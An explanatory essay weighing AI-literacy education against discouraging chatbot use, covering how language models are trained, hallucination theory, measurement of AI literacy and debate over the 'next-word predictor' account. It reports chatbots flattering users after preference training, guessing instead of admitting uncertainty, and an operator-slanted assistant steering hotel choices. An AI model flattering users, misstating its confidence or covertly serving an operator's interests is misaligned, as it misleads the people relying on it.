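# Teaching People How Language Models Work Versus Discouraging Their Use

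## How language models work, the harms at issue and the two proposals

A language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on large amounts of writing to continue a text, then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot lets people use such a model through a chat window. The best known is ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of separate people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites an earlier study in which OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their method can count someone with several accounts or devices more than once.

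Chatbots give wrong answers, flatter their users and do students' homework for them. People who worry about these problems disagree about the remedy. Some want to teach the public how language models work, on the theory that informed users make fewer mistakes. Others want to persuade people to use the models less or not at all. Each proposal depends on a view of what goes wrong and why. Much of what goes wrong starts with how developers build chatbots.

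### How developers make a chatbot

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. Software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A whole answer comes out this way, token by token. The probability of a passage of n tokens is the product of the steps, where the bar means "given":

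P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Even splitting text into tokens can contribute to errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as a few chunks of letters, so its input doesn't show the individual letters it needs to count.

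The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, including much of the public internet, and at each point compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the actual token gets a slightly higher probability next time. The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, shows this with GPT-2, a small and old base model. The columnist typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence as a history book might, with an invented politician who was "the first president ever to resign under fire", rather than naming Rutherford B. Hayes.

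Why would a program trained on true sentences produce false ones? Kalai and colleagues give a statistical answer. Suppose someone used the base model as a judge and gave it a mixture of statements, half valid and half erroneous, to sort. Call the share it sorts wrongly s. Their theorem sets a floor under the share of errors the same model produces when it writes:

error rate when writing ≥ 2s − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

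The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and it is typically small after pretraining. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern that a model could learn from other facts, so s is high and the floor rises with it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the base model will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Finished chatbots still invent birthdays. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

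The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the training on a smaller set of demonstrations, each one a request followed by an answer that somebody wrote or approved. After this stage, the likely continuation of a question is an answer to it. Demonstrations can also teach bad habits. If every demonstration that asks for a birthday ends in a date rather than "I don't know", the model learns to supply a date even for people who were barely mentioned in the pretraining text. New facts are also hard to add at this stage, according to research reviewed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Kalai and colleagues cite one experiment in which tuning on new information first made the model invent facts less often and later made it invent them more often.

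Developers then train the model on human preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes chatbots more useful and polite, but it can also make them flatter users. For example, a user might paste in a business plan with an obvious flaw and say he is proud of it. One answer praises the plan and the other points out the flaw. If raters prefer the praise often enough, training moves the model towards praise. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called sycophancy.

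*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a large-scale case from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. It is less clear how much the raters are to blame. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three preference datasets and found a weaker pattern. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Even a small bias in the data can matter, because training can strengthen it. *How RLHF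 Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this happens and proposes a change to the training that would prevent it.

Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess instead of expressing uncertainty.

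The company that runs a chatbot can still shape its answers after the model is trained. It usually places a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see, ahead of the conversation. A shop might use one to tell the model to be brief, stick to the shop's products and mention the house brand first. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a slanted assistant of this sort for an experiment. Participants chose among five hotels for a three-night stay in New York, on a budget of $200 a night, with recommendations from the assistant, which gave priority to certain hotels as "Featured". Anyone who took the advice for a neutral comparison would have been mistaken about whose interests it served.

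Many chatbots can also use tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a command to run code. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model continues. The columnist at The Argument, for example, asked Claude to find and install GPT-2 on her laptop, which took under five minutes. Search can correct many answers that the model alone would get wrong, but it can also introduce new mistakes. If a search returns a page with a museum's opening hours from three years ago, the chatbot may fluently repeat them. Kalai and colleagues note that the theorem about errors also covers models that search.

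A chatbot can give a user a wrong date, an undeserved compliment or a paid-for recommendation in the same confident prose, though these have different causes. Writers disagree about whether "it predicts the next word" is a fair description of a chatbot after further training.

### The harms

Six kinds of harm are in dispute between the two proposals.

- Acting on wrong answers. Health is the obvious case. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that Americans who use chatbots for health do so, among other reasons, to make their own diagnoses, and that nearly all of them find the information helpful. A diagnosis can seem helpful and be wrong.
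- Being persuaded. A chatbot can move someone's opinions or money in a direction that an operator chose, or that nobody chose. Besides the hotel assistant, Fan and colleagues tested one chatbot that asked for donations to a children's charity and another that tried to get money out of people for no stated cause at all.
- Emotional attachment. Some users come to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and may neglect other people or suffer when the company changes the product. Some services invite this. Character.ai, where people talk with invented characters, reaches 3% of American adults, according to the Pew Research Center poll that Novak (2026), in *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*, reports. Attachment can form to a general-purpose chatbot too.
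- Lost learning. A student who has a chatbot write the essay gets the essay and misses the practice. The same goes for an adult who stops working things out.
- Misuse. This covers harmful or improper use by ordinary people, such as handing in AI work that they have not checked or that the rules forbid. Attacks by criminals are a separate problem, which neither proposal sets out to solve.
- Costs to people other than the user. An illustrator may lose commissions to a program trained on her drawings. A client may pay for a report that nobody checked.

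*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national survey from May 2026 in which 39% of American users of language models thought they were growing too dependent on them for answers, 39% felt at times that they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated. These figures measure users' feelings, which may overstate the actual harm or greatly understate it, since someone whom a chatbot has successfully manipulated is unlikely to report it.

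### Counting mistaken reliance

A simple way to measure the harm of acting on wrong answers is to sort cases by whether the model's answer is right or wrong and whether the person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct reliance | Over-reliance (O) |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance (U) | Correct rejection |

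Let O be the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, and U the share of right answers that the person rejects. If e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the rate of mistaken reliance is

M = eO + (1 − e)U

Suppose a model is wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1), and a user accepts 60% of its wrong answers and rejects 10% of its right ones. Then M = 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15. A lesson on the failings of chatbots makes her warier of all its answers, so she accepts only 40% of the wrong ones but rejects 20% of the right ones. M rises to 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22. Her over-reliance has fallen by a third, but she makes more mistakes. If the lesson had not changed how she treated right answers, M would have dropped to 0.13.

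In general, a lesson lowers M only if O falls by more than (1 − e)/e times the rise in U. That factor is 9 if the model is wrong 10% of the time and 1 if it is wrong half the time, so indiscriminate suspicion does more harm when the model is more accurate.

M counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. A user who ignores a correct drug dose may only have to phone a pharmacist, while one who follows a wrong dose may end up in hospital. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does twenty times as much damage as rejecting a right one. The user's expected loss per answer is then 20 × 0.06 + 0.09 = 1.29 units before the lesson and 20 × 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.98 after the clumsy lesson that made her warier of everything. By this measure the lesson helped her, so any judgment of teaching depends on the stakes as well as on the two rates.

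The formula leaves out attachment, lost learning and the illustrator's case. It also works badly for people who never use a chatbot. They have O = 0 and U = 1, so M equals 1 − e, which is a very poor score when the model is good, even though they may get the right answer from a book or a doctor.

### The argument for teaching

Over-trust means believing a system to be more reliable, better informed or better intentioned than it is. The case for teaching treats over-trust as a curable ignorance, and it has six premises:

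1. People hold false beliefs about language models.
2. These beliefs cause over-trust and misuse.
3. Teaching corrects the beliefs.
4. Corrected beliefs change what people do.
5. The change is selective, so that people still use the good answers.
6. The result is less harm than discouraging use would bring.

The false beliefs in the first premise might be that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database of verified facts, that it will reliably admit when it has no answer, that its praise is an independent opinion, or that its recommendations are neutral. Each belief relates to how developers and operators make the product, which is why many people think explaining that process would help.

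The second premise is that misunderstanding how language models work causes the harms at issue. This is true of a student who hands in an unchecked essay because he believes chatbots do not invent references, but not of a classmate who knows they do and skips the check because the essay is due in an hour.

Proposals differ on whether the teaching in the third premise should explain how the model produces its output or only when it tends to fail and what to do then. Fan and colleagues designed a lesson of the first kind, a game called LLMimic that takes about fifteen minutes. The player plays a language model in training, first picking the most likely next token in pretraining, then imitating sample answers in instruction tuning, and finally choosing whichever of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward in preference training.

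The fourth premise separates learning from conduct, since a person may pass a quiz on hallucination and still copy out answers as before. The fifth premise is that O in the formula falls without U rising much. For persuasion and flattery, this premise must be read more broadly to mean that the person should resist disguised advertisements but still take good advice, and should discount empty praise but not earned praise.

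Only the last premise compares teaching people about AI with discouraging its use. Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, an essay by the scientists Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, defends it. They argue that refusal will not make AI go away, and that a public that ignores the technology will be "sitting ducks for bullshit and manipulation". They also argue that a campaign for abstinence would be unfair, because privileged people already use chatbots to write college essays and learn languages, and the campaign would mostly keep these benefits from everyone else. Moore and Ogbunu want people to understand AI partly so that they can resist it, and they think this understanding should inform any decision not to use it.

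### The argument for discouraging use

Discouraging use covers any attempt to make people use chatbots less or not at all, whether by request, moral appeal, warning, social norm or rule. Some of it is institutional. At New York Comic Con in 2025, as Undark reports, Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, promised that the publisher would not support AI-generated stories or artwork while he and a fellow executive were in charge. Other attempts are personal, such as a teacher's plea to a class or a friend's disapproval. The argument behind them is shorter than the argument for teaching:

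1. Some harms follow from use however well informed the user is.
2. People can be brought to abstain.
3. What they give up is worth less than the harm avoided.

Lost learning and harm to others are the natural examples for the first premise. A student who has a chatbot write her essay gets no practice at writing, even if she could explain preference training from memory. An illustrator replaced by a model loses the commission whether or not the customer understands tokens. The premise requires only enough such harms that a perfectly taught public would still suffer, or cause, serious harm.

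"Abstain" in the second premise can mean avoiding chatbots entirely, keeping them out of one activity, such as homework or companionship, or keeping them away from one group, such as young children. A narrower aim requires people to give up less but also prevents less harm. Whatever the aim, the premise is about what people do when others urge or order them to stop, not whether they ought to stop.

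The third premise compares a loss with a gain, and both include effects on people other than the user. Moore and Ogbunu's list of what people would give up includes help with code, data analysis, wedding lists and meeting summaries, as well as technical or artistic work by people who otherwise lack the skill or time. Most people in Rainie and Anderson's survey were generally positive about their own use, despite their worries. The size of the loss also depends on what replaces the chatbot. Someone who stops asking one about a rash may go to a doctor, search the web or do nothing, and the loss is quite different in each case.

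## What counts as understanding a language model

A person can understand a chatbot in several ways. A lesson that improves one kind of understanding may do nothing to improve the others or to reduce the harms they might have prevented.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Mechanistic knowledge means knowing how developers build a language model and how it produces its output, including tokens, probabilities, pretraining and the training that follows. Practical knowledge means knowing when a model is likely to fail and what to do about it. Someone who expects a chatbot to get an obscure person's birthday wrong, and looks it up elsewhere, has practical knowledge even if she doesn't know why chatbots get birthdays wrong. Knowledge of control means knowing who trained the model, who wrote the system prompt, and what they gain if the user follows the model's advice. Ethical and social knowledge means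 knowing how using a model affects other people and the user's own life, which includes knowing whose drawings went into the training data or what a teacher expects an essay to show.

An engineer who builds language models might give a coding agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a long task by itself, permission to change anything in her company's database when the task only requires reading it. She might also fail to open the log when the agent reports that all the tests passed. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competence with AI, lists both among the mistakes that people can make even though they answer conceptual questions about language models correctly.

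A retired bookkeeper who wrongly imagines that a chatbot contains an enormous encyclopaedia might still accept few of its wrong answers. She never acts on a figure until she has found it in a second place, a habit she formed over thirty years of checking her colleagues' figures. Her false theory may still hurt her when the chatbot recommends a hotel, because she wouldn't expect an encyclopaedia to favour hotels that pay. A man who writes system prompts for an online shop would notice that bias at once, but he might believe a birthday that the chatbot had invented.

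Ethical objections to using language models don't depend on how well someone thinks the models work. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) found that about 13% of the students it studied at an American university declined to use AI for ethical rather than practical reasons.

Practical knowledge is most directly relevant to wrong answers, knowledge of control to persuasion, and ethical knowledge to misuse and harm to others. Mechanistic knowledge protects people only through the conclusions they draw from it. Someone who knows about preference training can work out that a chatbot's praise is weak evidence of quality, and someone who knows about next-token prediction can work out that it may invent a reference. But a lesson may not teach these inferences, and learners may never make them on their own. It is less clear which kind of knowledge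 would help with attachment, because people can be fond of things they understand well.

### What definitions of AI literacy include

Researchers who study public understanding of AI usually call it AI literacy. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) gives a standard definition: a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. The definition does not require knowing how AI works. However, Long and Magerko group 17 competencies under five questions, and more than half fall under the question of how AI works.

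| Question | Competencies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | 4 | Tell products that use AI from those that don't |
| What can AI do? | 2 | Identify tasks that AI does well or badly, and decide when to use it |
| How does AI work? | 9 | Recognise that computers often learn from data |
| How should AI be used? | 1 | Describe different views on privacy, jobs, bias and other issues |
| How do people perceive AI? | 1 | Understand that people can program AI systems |

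The list's sources help explain its balance. Long and Magerko drew on 150 documents, including university syllabi, and observed that most research on AI education was about communicating how AI works. They focused on general ideas rather than the details of particular algorithms. Some of the nine mechanical competencies, such as the two about robots and sensors, have little to do with chatbots. The list also predates ChatGPT and does not include next-token prediction.

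Long and Magerko's competencies hardly cover who controls AI systems. The closest is recognising that humans program, choose and fine-tune these systems, which Long and Magerko treat as part of how AI works. They also want people to know about a system's funding and its creators' intentions, but they make designers responsible for disclosing these.

Ng, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizing AI literacy*, reviewed 30 articles and proposed four aspects: know and understand, use and apply, evaluate and create, and ethical issues. Knowing how a model works belongs to the first. According to Hossain, the first three match rising levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of learning from remembering facts up to creating things, while ethics applies across the levels. This ranking suggests that good evaluation builds on good understanding. The bookkeeper is a counterexample, since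 she evaluates answers well but poorly understands where they come from.

The definitions also change as researchers restate them. Hossain restates Long and Magerko's definition but adds the ability to "understand how AI functions", which the original does not include. When researchers report that "AI literacy" made a difference, the questions they asked participants are a better guide to what they mean by the term than the definition they cite.

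### Self-ratings and tests with right answers

Researchers measure AI literacy mainly by asking people to rate their own abilities or by setting questions with right answers. Self-rating became the dominant method. Verí cites a 2024 review in which Lintner found 16 scales, 13 of them self-reports.

On the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), respondents rate themselves on using, understanding and detecting AI, on AI ethics, and on related skills such as resisting AI's attempts to persuade them. An item of this type might have people rate how well they can explain what an AI system does. Pollsters use simpler self-report questions. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how confident they were in their ability to use chatbots. About 18% were extremely or very confident, 22% somewhat confident, and 8% not too or not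 at all confident. The other half did not use chatbots.

A test item, by contrast, has an answer that people can get wrong. For example, pollsters might ask what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question, and offer four options:

- guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned
- looking up the exact answer in a database
- following a script of prewritten responses
- passing on a reply that a human in the background writes

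The first option is right. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced a longer test, AICOS. Its 51 questions cover applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, as well as AI ethics and generative AI, which produces text or images.

Self-ratings may be a poor guide to what people know. Verí pooled three studies that gave the same people, 2,765 in all, both a self-rating and a test, and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.16), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of MAILS. The largest, which carries 77% of the weight, also reported a correlation and a significance level that don't fit its sample size.

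Another team, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), got a similar result with 288 teachers in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. According to Verí, the correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test ran from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves, and some were about right.

Random error in the measures could produce a low correlation even if people judged themselves well. The standard correction for this is

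corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the test × reliability of the self-rating)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. The 12-question short form of AICOS has a reliability of 0.71 and correlated at 0.05 with self-ratings. Even if the self-ratings were no more reliable than the test, the corrected correlation would be only 0.05 ÷ 0.71 = 0.07, so random error explains very little of the gap. The full AICOS also correlated at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge, far more than with self-ratings.

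A more likely explanation is that a wrong theory feels much like a right one. A man who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers has a theory, so he sees no reason to rate his understanding low. People also compare themselves with those around them, so an engineer among researchers may give herself a lower rating than the only manager in an office who uses ChatGPT gives himself. Some of the gap may not be a mistake, because a cook who gets good recipes from a chatbot every day can truthfully say that she uses AI well and still fail every question about how models are trained.

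The gap makes it hard to judge a lesson by self-ratings. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports a pilot programme in which 14 participants rated themselves significantly higher afterwards on eight of nine MAILS dimensions. Their average total for the six items on understanding AI rose from 34 to 52. They may have learned a great deal or just gained confidence. The exception was resistance to persuasion, which the paper suggests may need teaching of its own. But participants already rated themselves highly on that dimension at the start, at about 8.5 points per item, which was almost as high as their final scores for understanding, so their ratings may have had little room to rise.

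Verí describes GLAT, a test of 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. In one small study, GLAT scores predicted how well people did on AI-assisted tasks better than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did.

Since people who pass a test may still not check a chatbot's work, some researchers measure behavior more directly. Verí reports that Lau's team wrote a 13-item questionnaire about how people verify AI output, whether they want to understand it and how much they reflect on its use. People with higher scores checked in more ways and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. Self-reports of habits may therefore be more useful than self-reports of knowledge. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test built around tasks that people outside IT might do at work. Verí also reports that in US Navy robotics training, a realistic job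 scenario revealed more about applied ability than general tests did.

Badly worded questions can reverse the ranking. Hossain found that the students who used AI most selectively scored lowest on questions about their writing outcomes. The questions were worded "I use generative AI tools to achieve X", so a student who achieved X without AI had to disagree.

### What people think a chatbot does

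The argument for teaching starts from the premise that people hold false beliefs about language models. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the respondents' answers to four questions about what they know.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
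| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is it doing when it answers? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%; following a script: 21%; passing on a human's reply: 6% |
| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

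Regular use of chatbots did not correct the belief that their replies come from a database. Among regular users, 27% correctly answered how a chatbot replies and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. On hallucination, 49% of users and 52% of non-users answered correctly, a difference too small to mean much in a poll with a margin of error of 3.2 points.

Some of the people who chose the database may be less wrong than they seem. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and someone who has watched one do so might reasonably prefer "looking up" to "guessing", which sounds too dismissive for a program that is usually right. The poll is also more than a year old. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, although people can hear a lot about them without learning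 how they work.

Even with these allowances, the first premise holds for mechanics. For about half the public, it also holds for an important piece of practical knowledge, the fact that chatbots make things up. None of the four questions covered system prompts or paid recommendations, so the answers don't show how much people know about control.

The second premise, that false beliefs cause over-trust and misuse, needs different evidence. *How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database are likely to trust it too much. That is plausible, but the pollsters did not watch anyone use a chatbot. Trust might also cause the false belief, since a person who has had a hundred good answers may conclude that the chatbot must be looking them up.

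### Whether laypeople need the mechanics

Mike Caulfield, who teaches students to check what they read online, asked in September 2025 whether students need to know how language models work or be able to predict what the models will do. His question suggests judging any explanation by whether students can predict a model's behavior better after the lesson than before.

By this standard, a lot of knowledge about a model's mechanics is of little use. A nurse who knows that a model predicts tokens still doesn't know whether it will convert a dose correctly, and she would learn more from an afternoon of giving it doses she can check. Caulfield's teaching is practical too. On the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed, he described getting students to treat a chatbot's response as part of a longer process, in which they ask follow-up questions that steer the model towards the kinds of source that matter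 for the question rather than towards the answer they would like.

Loki zen, a non-programmer who teaches professionals what AI is and whether to use it, argued in an online discussion for teaching some of how models work. In Loki zen's view, "check its work" has become an empty phrase, because people who demonstrate AI products recite it as a disclaimer while advertising benefits that exist only if the buyer does not check. Loki zen also considers a list of weaknesses inadequate by itself, because a customer who never learned the reason for a weakness cannot judge a salesman's claim that the latest update has fixed it.

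Such lists age quickly. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion or social interaction. Someone who had memorised that would have been poorly prepared for a chatbot that can write sonnets and comfort grieving people.

Loki zen gives the example of language models making misleading generalisations when they summarise scientific papers, which newer models did more than older ones. Loki zen first thought models were simply bad at this, but after more reading came to suspect that companies had traded scientific precision for the general public's idea of helpfulness. If so, the fault might be quite fixable. This reasoning depends as much on knowing what the companies want as on knowing how the models work, and none of it requires programming.

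Loki zen also reports that professionals who hear an explanation of text prediction and the training that follows it see why they should check the output, and are more likely to say later that they do. This is one teacher's impression and relies on trainees' own accounts.

A person can know why a model has a weakness without knowing whether developers have found a way around it. Models still receive words as tokens rather than individual letters, yet Bergstrom and West, in *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, describe miscounting the letters in "strawberry" as a problem of early versions. But knowing the reason helps the customer ask a better question. If she knows that birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, she can ask whether the new version looks them up or declines to answer, instead of whether it is smarter.

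Bergstrom and West wrote a guide for instructors who use their online course on living with language models. They say they do not aim to teach the mechanics. They place the course in the humanities and call it a "when-to," "why-to" and, most importantly, "why-not-to" course. Students write possible uses of a chatbot on sticky notes and arrange them from terrible to great. They look for errors in Google's AI summaries and discuss why Google would put those summaries above its search results. They also ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly to see how much the answers vary. Most of this is practical knowledge, with some knowledge of control and a good deal of ethics. The course also combines the two proposals for protecting the public, since a student may leave it better informed and less inclined to use a chatbot.

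The first lesson is titled "Autocomplete in overdrive", and its thesis, as Downes (2025) quotes it, begins "LLMs are predictive text generators." For more technically minded students, the guide suggests discussing embeddings, which represent words as points in a space with many dimensions. Even a course that claims not to teach mechanics starts with a little, so much of the disagreement is about how much to teach.

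Ithaka S+R's *The Value of Skepticism in the Age of AI* describes a programme that gave university instructors a similar lesson. They learned that a model selects the most likely next word, a simplified account that the report says in a footnote is sufficient for most users. But the report also advises instructors to think of a chatbot as a collaborator "incapable of saying, 'I don't know.'" Chatbots sometimes do say it, although much of their training rewards guessing. A student who has been taught that chatbots can't say it, and then sees one do so, has some reason to doubt the rest of the lesson.

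John Mount gives a different reason for teaching some mechanics in a note quoted in Curated SQL's *Building a Mental Model of LLMs* (2026). He argues that people without even a primitive picture of the mechanism tend to fall into "disempowering anthropomorphic language", meaning they talk about the program as if it were a person. If he is right, teaching mechanics might reduce attachment in a way that a list of common errors could not.

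*Explaining the joke* (2025) rejects the idea that students need special lessons of either kind. A perfect chatbot could teach people how to use it. Because real chatbots are imperfect, the essay argues, teachers do most good by teaching skills that also let students notice when a model is inventing things or writing empty prose. A historian can spot a fictitious treaty without knowing what a token is. Bergstrom and West make a related point in their course, that the less people know about a subject, the more credible they find ChatGPT on it. But people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject. A woman who asks about a rash, for example, has to decide whether to believe the answer without a dermatologist's training.

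## Is "it predicts the next word" a good explanation?

A lesson about language models can protect people only if it is true and helps them guess what a chatbot will do. The public most often hears that the program predicts the next word. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, an interviewee in Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) was already calling AI "a word prediction algorithm" that can't reason about the world. Children now get a gentler version in Hi, Bot's *Language models guess the next piece*, which begins with "The cat sat on the" and asks what a reader would need to understand to guess the last word of a mystery novel.

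For many listeners, the next-word account would replace a worse one, the belief in a database of answers that was so common in the poll analysed in *How do people think AI works?*

### Harper's case

Tyler Austin Harper argued for the next-word account in a June 2025 Atlantic essay, "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works". *The Dangers of GenAI and AI illiteracy* quotes it at length. He wrote that language models are "impressive probability gadgets" that produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and that they do not think, feel or understand. He called people who don't know this "AI illiterate" but blamed the industry more than the public.

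Harper's argument starts from the habit of taking fluent language as the sign of a mind, which works well among humans. Chatbots trigger the same habit, and executives encourage it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that one model made users feel they were "talking to a thoughtful person", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promoted AI friends for the lonely. Harper warned that people who believe chatbots have minds may enter "corrosive relationships" with them, whether intellectual, spiritual or romantic. A Dutch summary of the essay, *The Atlantic 06-06-25 What happens when people don't understand how AI works*, recounts his worst cases, in which users came to believe that a chatbot was a divine guide or that they were sages themselves. Harper ended with the hope that Americans, most of whom already distrust AI, might escape the worst if they also learned what it can do and which parts of life it should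 not replace.

Part of this doesn't depend on how the models work. Harper observed that a friend is someone whose inner life we have to consider and negotiate with, so a "personalised" friend misses the point of friendship. A reader who thinks chatbots reason very well could still agree with this argument.

Next-word prediction is also only part of the cause of the harm he feared. *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to a psychiatric journal about chatbot-linked delusions, lists three features that could contribute to them: the chat format makes it easy to treat the program as a person, companies optimise it for engagement, which makes it flattering, and text prediction makes its output match what the user wrote. The letter objects to offering AI literacy as the remedy when the product's design is at fault.

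The lesson is also easy to garble. *The Dangers of GenAI and AI illiteracy* repeats Harper's argument with approval but adds that a model is "merely a database" of everything anyone has written or drawn, with an algorithm on top to predict what comes next. This reintroduces the belief the lesson should have removed.

### Piper's reply

The columnist Kelsey Piper answered Harper in The Argument in 2026. She called the next-word account "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but still mislead the educated people who repeat them. She objected that the account describes base models, which hardly anyone uses, while readers take it to describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

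Her main example is GPT-2's continuation of "who was the president in 1880", which she typed without a capital letter or a question mark. The model invented a president who resigned and who was elected to Congress in 1887, and it closed a bracket that nobody had opened. In books and articles, such a phrase is often part of a longer sentence about somebody, as in "Hayes (who was the president in 1880) was elected…". The stray bracket shows that GPT-2 was completing a sentence of that kind. The grammar is nearly perfect but the history is nonsense, because the model's training rewarded facts only so far as they helped to predict the text, and a model that small had learned few of them.

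Piper then added "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated this as part of the text and continued in prose about a Mrs. Taylor, her sons and a letter of 1881. Claude wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes and, when Piper asked for criticism, said that "Rutherford" spoiled the metre.

Piper has little evidence for her conclusion that almost all the intelligent behavior people see in chatbots comes from the later training. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and she concedes that it is a weak predictor. The result also depends on the prompt. If she had typed a page of quiz questions, each followed by its answer, the likely continuation of the last question would have been an answer, and a large base model would probably have got it right. The first reader to comment on the column, who like Piper measured nothing, took the opposite view that nearly all the information is already in the base model and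 tuning only shifts the probabilities.

Another of her arguments fails for a similar reason. She argues that chatbots can write surprising text on request, which seems impossible for a program that only picks likely words. But how likely a word is depends on everything that came before it, including the request, so surprising text is likely after someone asks for it.

### Output, training goal and ability

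The same reader wrote that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." This correctly describes how LLMs produce text, and McGoldrick (2026) accepts it in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*. A tuned model still generates text one token at a time, as GPT-2 does. Much of the disagreement disappears once people distinguish how a model produces text from the goal of its training and the abilities that result.

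Knowing that a model produces text one token at a time rules out very little about what it can write. Any process that produces text can be described by the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If an author wrote only correct proofs, each possible next word would have some probability given the words before it, and a program that drew its words from exactly those probabilities would also write only correct proofs. Producing one token at a time has practical drawbacks, since an early mistake stays in the text the model continues from, but it doesn't limit how good the text can be.

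Developers, meanwhile, change the goal in the course of training. In pretraining they adjust the model to raise

average of log P(actual next token | text so far), over text that people wrote

and in reinforcement learning they adjust it to raise

average of R(whole answer), over answers that the model wrote

where R is a reward. In preference training, R stands for what human raters like. In the method McGoldrick emphasises, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, for instance by comparing the solution of an equation with the known one or by running tests on a piece of code. If a model solves a hard equation in four attempts out of a hundred, training makes the steps in those four more probable, and the next hundred may contain ten successes. No human need have written any of them down. "Prediction" is an odd word for this, because there is no existing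 text for the model to get right.

McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One was trained on grandmasters' games and plays the move a grandmaster would probably play. The other, an idealised engine, has searched every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor. Today's chatbots fall somewhere between the two, because developers first train them to imitate and then train them on results.

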